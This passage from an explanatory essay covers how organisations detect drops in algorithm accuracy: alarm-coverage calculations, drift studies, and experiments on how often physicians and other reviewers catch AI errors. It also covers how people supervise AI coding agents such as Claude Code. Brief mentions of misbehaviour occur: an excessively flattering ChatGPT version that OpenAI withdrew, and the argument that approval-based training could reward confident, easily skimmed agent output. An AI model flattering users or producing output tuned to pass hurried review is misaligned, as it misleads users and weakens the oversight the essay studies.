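OpenAI's investigation of its own programming tool, Codex, was less clear-cut. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the company began it because users were complaining, although its headline figures showed no problem. Engineers found several small causes but no single large one. The small causes included some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more and more extra tools to Codex, which OpenAI advises against. Complaints can therefore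 increase partly because people have started to use a product differently. But the investigation was not exhaustive. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch reports finding a fault that had been in the tool for a month when OpenAI published its conclusions.

| Change | Began | Ended or came to light | Time | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test kit at Clalit | March 2023 | Flagged mid-2023 | About 3 months | Automatic check of input data |
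| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | First fix 4 September 2025 | 30 days | User complaints |
| Fault in Codex | 1 October 2025 | Reported 8 January 2026 | 99 days | An outside developer |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Reversed 7 April 2026 | 34 days | User complaints |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Fixed 10 April 2026 | 15 days | User complaints |
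| Shorter replies in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | Reversed 20 April 2026 | 4 days | Wider tests, after complaints |

The suppliers give few figures for how many more answers were wrong, so their accounts are better evidence of how long faults last than of how much damage the faults do.

### Slow declines

Deployed software often gets worse slowly, unlike the sudden drop in Mateos-Garcia's argument. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four declined gradually, even though nobody changed the software. One system predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care within a day. At first, it had an 82% chance of giving a higher score to a patient who would need intensive care than to one who wouldn't. That chance fell to 81% in the first six months of use and 78% after that. The system's estimates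 of the size of the risk went wrong sooner, so it could still put patients in roughly the right order while misjudging how many were in danger.

*High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time. It warns against reading the 91% as the share of medical tools that will fail.

Reviewers are less likely to notice a slow decline because no day looks much worse than the day before. To detect it, they have to compare the error rate they find with a fixed standard, such as the rate when the organisation first approved the algorithm. Regular retraining may help too. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used data from 2018 to 2023 to test software that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The software's average accuracy was 83.0% without retraining and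 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better.

### What reviewers contribute after a drop

Reviewers correct more errors once accuracy drops, but a small team still recovers little of the loss. If reviewers check 400 of the 100,000 daily matches, they correct 80 errors a day after the drop instead of 8. Those corrections are worth $800 a day, against a daily loss of $180,000. The team is valuable mainly because the rise from 8 to 80 corrections is a warning that accuracy has dropped.

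A rise in corrections can warn that accuracy has fallen, but only if the organisation records every correction and compares the total with what is normal. Each reviewer sees only a few errors and can't tell whether colleagues are also seeing more than usual. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, observes that a clinician can recognise a plain contradiction at the bedside. Yet in a case he examines, clinicians using sepsis-prediction software did not notice that its risk estimates had become unreliable across patients as a group.

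Reviewers can provide this warning even if they make too many mistakes to be worth employing as correctors. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions. They change 3.4% of decisions when the system is 98% accurate and 15.6% when it is 80% accurate, an increase that is easy to notice. If the organisation only wants the warning, it can ask reviewers to mark errors without changing anything, so that wrongly marking a correct decision does no harm.

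This works only if reviewers keep judging independently. If they trust the algorithm too much, they may accept its new errors, and the correction rate will hardly change. Sánchez reports that wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained to use AI.

An organisation that stops human review also loses this measurement. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen if British hospitals let software report healthy X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would then have no radiologists' reports on those images to audit for discrepancies. The article suggests that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. It says that relying on reports of harm instead would not be enough, since people seldom file them for medical devices.

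### How many checks an alarm needs

A short extension of Mateos-Garcia's model gives an estimate of how much checking an alarm requires, which he does not calculate himself. The numbers here are illustrative.

Let n be the number of decisions a day and k the coverage, so that reviewers make kn checks a day. On any given day there is a chance λ that accuracy drops by an amount Δ. After a drop, a share e of checks finds an error, and reviewers raise the alarm once they have caught m errors within a short period. In normal times each check has a net cost c′, which is the reviewer's pay for that check minus the average value of the errors it corrects. Checking therefore costs, on a normal day,

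knc′

After a drop, reviewers catch kne errors a day, so the alarm takes m/(kne) days. Until then the service loses nΔ(r + p) a day. Multiplying the delay by the daily loss gives the cost of one drop, mΔ(r + p)/(ke). Since a drop happens with probability λ each day, the average daily loss is

λmΔ(r + p)/(ke)

More coverage raises the cost of checking and lowers the loss from drops. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cheapest coverage:

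k = √(λmΔ(r + p)/(n·e·c′))

The formula leaves out the few errors that reviewers correct during the delay and assumes the service can restore accuracy as soon as the alarm sounds.

Suppose the service makes 100,000 matches a day and its accuracy drops from 98% to 80% on average once every 200 days, so λ is 0.005 and Δ is 0.18. Correcting an error is worth $10, and each check costs a net 30 cents before the drop. After the drop, one check in five finds an error, and the alarm goes off once checkers have found ten. The cheapest coverage is then about 0.4% of matches, or roughly 390 checks a day, which takes 13 hours of work at two minutes a check.

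The alarm comes about three hours after the drop, when the service has lost roughly $23,000. Averaged over all days, drops cost $116 a day and checking costs the same, a total of $232. Without reviewers, the service would lose an average of $900 a day if complaints took one day to reveal each drop, and $9,000 if they took ten. Reviewers are therefore worth paying unless something else would reveal the drop within about six hours. None of the faults in the table above was found that fast, but many were probably much smaller than 18 percentage points, and a large drop would bring complaints sooner.

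The service can't know λ precisely, but if drops are four times as common as it assumed, its average daily cost will be only 25% above the lowest possible. Working hours may matter more, because the three-hour delay is based on reviewers working around the clock. If they leave at six in the evening and accuracy drops at seven, the service will lose more than $100,000 before they return at nine the next morning.

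As the service grows, it can check a smaller share of its decisions, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many decisions reviewers examine rather than what share. Ten times as many decisions need only about three times as many checks. With a million matches a day, the cheapest coverage falls to about 0.12%, or around 1,200 checks a day, and reviewers raise the alarm in about an hour. Mateos-Garcia's warning about review costs therefore applies much less to raising the alarm than to correcting errors.

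The calculation also applies to the service that checks one in a hundred of its million daily matches at a net cost of $3,000 a day. The need for an alarm would justify about an eighth of those checks, at a net cost of around $370 a day. The service would need another reason to keep the rest.

### False alarms and small drops

At 98% accuracy, 390 checks turn up about eight errors on a normal day, so raising the alarm at ten errors in a day would cause a false alarm about one day in four. Requiring ten errors within six hours works much better. A lower threshold would save time and money but soon produce false alarms.

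| Errors needed within six hours | Cheapest number of checks a day | Average time to the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 212 | 1.7 hours | 3 days |
| 5 | 274 | 2.2 hours | 19 days |
| 7 | 324 | 2.6 hours | 6 months |
| 10 | 387 | 3.1 hours | 19 years |

The times are approximate. The last column assumes that the service starts a new count every six hours and that errors occur independently. In practice, errors cluster, for example when one odd advertising campaign causes the algorithm to make several errors, so false alarms would be more common. Requiring five errors instead of ten would save the service about $68 a day. This is worthwhile if investigating a false alarm costs less than about $1,300.

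Small drops in accuracy are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong and a fault spoils another 0.8%, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first. Detecting the rise from 2% to 2.8% takes about 3,000 checks, or eight days at 390 checks a day, if the organisation accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the change. Detecting a rise from 2% to 20% takes only 18 checks.

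A large fall in accuracy for a small group looks like a small fall overall. At Mount Sinai, the software predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up 0.07% of its predictions, so a random sample of 390 predictions a day would include about two of them a week. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average figures can hide a decline among some patients.

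The organisation can sample each important group separately, but it has to choose the groups beforehand, and every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. In one of the MedLog trials, an automatic monitor compared how well software predicted organ failure in women and men in intensive care. In early February 2026, the gap in accuracy briefly crossed the warning line and then narrowed. *A global log for medical AI* attributes the spike to small numbers of patients.

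### When the right answer comes late

A check reveals an error only if the reviewer can tell that the decision is wrong. A reviewer may recognise an unsuitable advert in a few seconds, but can't mark a forecast right or wrong until the event has had time to happen. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital usually knew after 1 to 3 days whether a patient had needed intensive care. The wait was 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for the outcomes that one system predicted from scans, and 2 to 8 weeks for some diagnoses.

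More checking does not shorten this wait. If reviewers could judge an advert match only after two weeks, the detection delay would be 14 days plus about three hours, and doubling the number of checks would save only an hour and a half. Each drop in accuracy would cost the service about $2.5 million before the first useful check. Under the formula, the cheapest coverage would stay the same, because checking more decisions would not reduce that loss.

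An organisation in this position needs evidence it can use before outcomes are known. Kopanitsa found that missing or late input data gave earlier warning than outcomes did. In the two systems for acutely ill patients, for example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly missing when the software made predictions, and the risk estimates became less accurate over the same period. The study covers only four systems at one organisation, and it does not establish that the missing data caused the decline.

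### Automatic monitors

Software has an advantage over human review of a sample because it can check every input for such changes with little effort. The monitor at Clalit detected a change too slight to notice in any single file. Monitoring could also help where an algorithm's output is falsely reassuring. In the MedLog trial in intensive care, staff used software that predicts organ failure partly from blood tests for lactate. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average risk score dropped from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last lactate test grew older. A clinician might mistake the falling score for recovery, but a monitor that tracked the test's age could flag the test as out of date.

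But a monitor that examines only inputs can't detect whether decisions are wrong. It may raise an alarm over a harmless or nearly harmless change, such as the shift at Clalit. It may also miss errors that arise when familiar inputs start to mean something different, as when a respectable channel begins to publish hoaxes in the same style as its earlier reports. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients, while direct monitoring of outcomes needs right answers that may not be available.

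People can provide some of those answers by reviewing a sample of decisions, if they are able to judge them. This takes work, so researchers are looking for substitutes. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using a group of models to estimate, scan by scan, how far doctors should trust another program that looks for bleeding in the brain. This avoids the wait for radiologists to label scans, but the monitoring models could make the same mistakes as the program.

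Automatic monitoring is also less common than one might expect. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports to monitor AI in radiology. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) say that even there the closer attention to monitoring is recent, and that few others have published practical experience of it.

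### Staged releases and automatic shut-offs

In a staged release, an organisation uses a new version for a small share of decisions before extending it to the rest. The old version handles the other decisions, so the organisation can compare the two under the same conditions. If the video service tried a new algorithm on 1% of its matches, a drop to 80% accuracy would cost $1,800 a day, a hundredth of the full loss. Reviewers would have to focus on those matches, since a random sample of 390 from all matches would include only about four of them. If they checked only those matches, they would still raise the alarm in about three hours, after the service had lost around $230.

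An organisation can also run the software on live cases without acting on its output. *From prediction to practice* describes a hospital that did this for 13 months with a model that predicted missed scan appointments. The model did worse than in earlier tests. One likely reason is that staff had begun to record the purpose of appointments more often. They had previously left it out for 13–15% of appointments, and its absence had been the model's most useful clue.

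Staged releases do not protect against changes that happen after the release, such as a pandemic, and they can miss faults that are rare at first. Anthropic's misrouting affected few requests for more than three weeks, until the company changed an unrelated part of its system. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that its customers use. After the faults of 2026, Anthropic also promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for any change that might make its models less capable.

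An automatic shut-off stops an algorithm when a measurement crosses a limit, such as when complaints or corrections suddenly rise. It can act at night and without a manager's approval, but it works only if someone is measuring the errors that matter.

Stopping the algorithm also prevents only part of the loss. If the advert algorithm were at 80% accuracy, shutting it off would save the $100,000 a day that bad matches cost. But until somebody repaired the algorithm, the service would still lose the $80,000 a day that it used to earn. Repairs can take a while. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the lost reasoning in its programming tool. Stopping a healthy algorithm because of a false alarm would also cost the service about $3,300 an hour.

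One compromise is to set two limits. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds for software that examines tissue samples. Crossing a threshold might lead to an investigation or, if patients could be in danger, a temporary suspension. The paper also recommends a plan for returning to an earlier version. This helps when an update caused the problem, as when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. When the world has changed, an earlier version may be no better, because its training data are at least as old.

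## How well people catch an algorithm's errors

The reviewers in the advert example catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions. In several recent experiments, professionals did much worse on one or both counts. Reviewers with a low catch rate correct fewer errors and take longer to notice that accuracy has dropped.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI they rely on starts to fail. They recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in tests, but they had set its advice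 by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half listened first and gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change it. Psychologists call this second arrangement cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people think for themselves before the AI's advice can influence them.

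With the AI's advice, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the AI alone, because they rejected some of its bad advice, but worse than unaided physicians. The unaided figure comes from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the advice, and it stayed about level across all four blocks. That group recognised abnormal heart sounds as well as before, but gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed.

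Since the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, the share of right answers there is also the catch rate. It was 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The first block gives a rough estimate of the false override rate. The AI was right 90% of the time there and participants 81%, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how many of its errors they caught. If they caught 58% there too, they rejected about 16% of the correct advice. By the formula for fallible reviewers, people with those two rates lower accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 78% of the time.

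Few of the doctors noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes. Yet the published averages imply that the doctors disagreed with the AI on between 9% and 29% of recordings in the first block and on 58% in the last. A hospital that counted disagreements would have had a clear warning, because the rate at least doubled.

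Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help participants. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their reported confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with the AI, after reading that it was 96% accurate, may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes.

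Unlike in a hospital, participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, but they also had no time pressure and could replay each recording as often as they liked. The experiment's AI went from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, which seldom happens with a real one. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, although the steady unaided scores suggest that neither had much effect. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning, so some of the errors there may have come from a confusing display.

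### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

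Physicians who received the normal recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This is an average over all the cases, including three in which both groups received the same sound advice. If the faulty advice didn't affect scores on those three, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

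People may also fail to correct the errors that matter most. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test. They received estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust them. Those who could were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they changed it by less. This happened whether the estimate came from the model or from people, so trust in machines cannot be the whole explanation. The students had only short profiles to work from, so a badly wrong estimate may have looked as plausible as a good one.

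Reviewers also miss errors because it is hard to keep looking carefully for something that rarely appears. Someone who spends two minutes on each advert match gets through about 240 in an eight-hour day. If the algorithm is 98% accurate, about five of these are wrong. If it is 99.9% accurate, the reviewer sees an error about once every four working days.

Claude Code is a programming agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and changing files. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used this mode in a test environment. In each session, one of the approval requests showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared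 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The decline may also be partly because people who approve everything quickly see more requests, and so make up a larger share of those who reach the later ones. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Still, the test shows how little protection a person can provide even when the error is obvious to anyone who reads it.

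In the advert example, perfect reviewers would raise the alarm about three hours after the drop to 80% accuracy. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of errors would need about 23 hours, and the service would lose roughly $170,000 in the meantime. If the alarm required ten errors within six hours, these reviewers would hardly ever set it off.

The third cause is loss of skill. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before AI became routine in their work, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so other changes could have contributed, and Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs further testing. In a separate randomised trial, doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients with AI's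 help and 40.4% without it. A hospital's results might therefore improve for years while its doctors became less able to work without the software.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how these problems combine for people who operate automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch and to step in when it fails. The failures are likely to be unusual and difficult, but the operator has a poor idea of what the system has been doing and little recent practice, which becomes rarer as the automation improves.

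Using human review as a buffer against sudden errors depends on reviewers continuing to catch errors at the same rate when the algorithm's accuracy drops. Bainbridge's argument is a serious problem for this, because she would expect reviewers to be least prepared just after a long period of reliable performance, which is when they have to catch sudden errors.

### When people and algorithms do better together

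*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial in a US county's child protection service, provides the best evidence that professionals can use an algorithm without simply obeying it. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they send an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a randomly chosen set of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult an algorithm that gave each child a score from 1 to 20. The score used the family's past records to estimate the risk that the child would be placed in foster care within two years. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

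Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children when the team handling their case had access to the algorithm. Teams with access investigated about as many families as teams without it, but they investigated more of the children who were coming to harm. They did not investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that the score drew attention to facts the algorithm could not use, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

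The trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that workers using the algorithm would probably have protected children better than the algorithm alone. This estimate is less certain than the finding that injuries fell. The algorithm also did not break down during the trial, so the workers' success does not show that they would notice a drop in its accuracy.

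The social workers could read what the caller had said about the child that week, while the algorithm used only past records. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had the same recording that the AI had supposedly analysed, so they had less reason to think they knew better than the AI. An organisation deciding where to place reviewers could start by asking what information they can get that the software lacks.

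Large trials in breast screening also support combining people and software. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual double reading among 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI support find more cancers, though the trial did not measure how often they corrected the AI's mistakes.

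Diagnosis from a written case has gone less well. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently ignored or overrode much of its correct advice, and with a more accurate model they could reject even more.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

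Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. As an exception, Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

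Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. The promise of a human check reassures officials and the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that both groups would otherwise have rejected. When it goes wrong, frontline staff get the blame, although their superiors chose the system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green thinks discretion is unlikely to remove the errors. He says that if officials trust a tool so little that people must keep overriding it, they should improve it or stop using it.

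Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives this argument some support. When students had to accept an estimate unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by seven percentage points. They also felt more confident in their predictions, although their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The effect was modest, however, and students choosing advice in a laboratory are in a very different position from a government buying software.

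The strongest argument against Green is that poor reviewers can still be much better than none. In the heart-sound experiment, participants were right 58% of the time when the AI they used was always wrong, and they also did better than the AI when it was right 50% or 60% of the time. Michigan's automated fraud findings were also wrong less often when a person had reviewed them. If an organisation is going to use a failing algorithm, reviewers who catch half its errors could prevent a great deal of harm.

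But an organisation may have better options than leaving the algorithm unchecked, such as having people decide without it. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians did better unaided than with a failing AI, so a hospital that knew about the failure should have switched off the AI and let its doctors work alone. Courts could do the same, since a judge hears every case anyway, but a video service with millions of uploads could not, because people could never make all the decisions themselves. Green's objection is therefore stronger where reviewers could do the whole job than where there are too many decisions for them to make.

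The hospital doesn't know in advance when the AI will fail, so it has to weigh a long period of useful advice against occasional periods of harmful advice. It also needs to know how its staff behave in both. Green proposes that public agencies produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

### People who supervise AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is harder than checking adverts, because the agent may take hundreds of steps that are each reasonable alone but harmful in combination. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of such systems weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

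According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how well people catch errors. The test with planted commands is better evidence, and in it people approved most of the dangerous commands too. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them have probably changed their minds rather than found an error in the plan, but people do seem to think harder about one large decision than about many small ones.

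In Anthropic's test, adding a person behind an automatic check would have caught few more dangerous commands. The company's software blocked 89% of them and let 116 through, and the human testers had rejected only six of those 116.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (being in the loop) to intervening when something needs correcting (being on the loop).

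That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also don't show how many errors people let pass. Within Anthropic, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The averages don't show whether staff intervened less because the agent needed less help or because they were paying less attention.

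Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Few of the developers watched an agent while it was running, and those who did mostly skimmed its account of what it was doing. The developers put more effort into preparation. Some listed things the agent must never delete, and many divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.

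The developers did most of their checking afterwards, which was hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how the code worked in order to change something as small as a font size. When a developer asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might also change other parts, so the developer had to review everything again. To save time, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others were much stricter with code that would become part of a larger system, and one read and approved every line.

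Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced users at well-resourced companies. They expect people with less experience to find supervision harder. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on longer tasks, so reading every line has probably become less practical.

Poor supervision might also make the next version of an agent worse, because AI companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. That would make errors even harder for users to notice. The paper does not measure whether this has happened.

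Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but evidence of lasting harm to supervisors is still limited. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and Anthropic's test measured a decline within single sessions, not over months or years.

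### Designing the work of review

Showing reviewers when to be suspicious can help them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. As in the earlier trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three AI models from different families produced the ratings. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

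The physicians saw both kinds of cue together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light depends on other models detecting the error. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors on purpose, and a different model may detect such an error more easily than one it would make itself. If all the models made the same error, the light would be green and the physician might become even less suspicious.

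Explaining an algorithm's recommendations has had mixed results. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases, and the form of the explanation affected the results. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step explanations of the AI's reasoning improved accuracy the most, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, whereas a list looks thorough but gives them little to check.

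Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer did not work in an experiment on heart sounds, although some earlier experiments on other tasks had found that it reduces reliance on AI. Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate while the AI deteriorated, and the harm came when they could revise those answers after seeing the AI's. This suggests that a hospital could instead have one doctor record a judgement without ever seeing the AI's advice, and send any disagreement to a second doctor who does not know which answer came from the AI. The experiment did not test this arrangement. Because it requires a full reading of each case, it would suit a random sample better than every decision.

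Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list other measures, including breaks, rotation between tasks and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving the work. They also suggest recording how long reviews take, since a reviewer who speeds up but approves just as much may have stopped reading. They say these proposals still need evaluation. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test makes breaks seem sensible, but the company did not test whether a break restores attention. More time might not help a reviewer who defers to the AI, as participants did with heart sounds they could replay at will.

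Grimon and Mills suspect that discussing cases in a group helped the social workers, because colleagues could contribute different facts. All the teams worked this way, so the trial could not compare group decisions with individual ones.

Planting known errors lets an organisation estimate its reviewers' catch rate, even if it doesn't improve their attention. Normally the organisation knows which errors they caught but not how many they missed. If it secretly adds 100 known errors to their work and they find 70, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. In the advert example, at 50 cents a check, this costs $50 plus the work of preparing the errors. The organisation has to stop the planted decisions from taking effect. It also has to make them resemble real mistakes, because otherwise the result will be of little use for judging the reviewers' ordinary work.

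Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or receive more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might reject anything doubtful. They would then catch more planted errors but also override more correct decisions, so the organisation has to measure both rates.

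## Harms that appear late or stay hidden

An organisation has to estimate the penalty for an error to decide how much checking to pay for. The penalty is $9 in the advert example, but a real video service would estimate it from lost viewers, complaints and refunds. If those losses come late, or the service does not measure them, the estimate will be too low and the service will pay for too few checks.

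### Penalties that arrive late

Suppose a bad match still costs the service $9, but offended viewers and advertisers take six months to leave. Until then, the service's records show no penalty. A manager who relied on them would set p at zero, which would lower the break-even accuracy from 95% to 50%. If the algorithm were 90% accurate, each check would really save a dollar, but the manager would think it saved 10 cents and cost 50, so the service would dismiss its reviewers. At 100,000 matches a day, the algorithm would make about 1.8 million errors before the first viewers left, and those errors would cost the service around $16 million.

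A manager who knew about the coming losses would hardly need to change the calculation, because $9 in six months is worth almost as much as $9 today. Delay is harmful because the manager doesn't know about those losses. Early losses can also be a poor guide to later ones. In the appendix to the Robohub post, Mateos-Garcia notes that penalties may rise as an organisation becomes more prominent and its mistakes attract more attention, or fall as users get used to the mistakes.

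### Predictions that come true because of the decision

When a prediction influences what happens next, the records may never contradict it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses tumour growth to predict who will survive another six months, and it treats only the patients who are expected to. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from patients who would benefit and giving it to patients who do not.

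Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, 60% and 20% do. Once the hospital follows the model, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours halves. Yet a common measure of the model's accuracy, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died (counting ties as half), rises from 60% to 71%.

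A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, and the drugs work, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen. A monitor that watches for drops in accuracy might flag this model but miss the harm in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the same rise in accuracy can accompany harm or benefit, depending on whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Their proof covers models that use a single yes-or-no feature. In their simulations, harmful models that looked accurate also appeared when treatment effects were of ordinary size.

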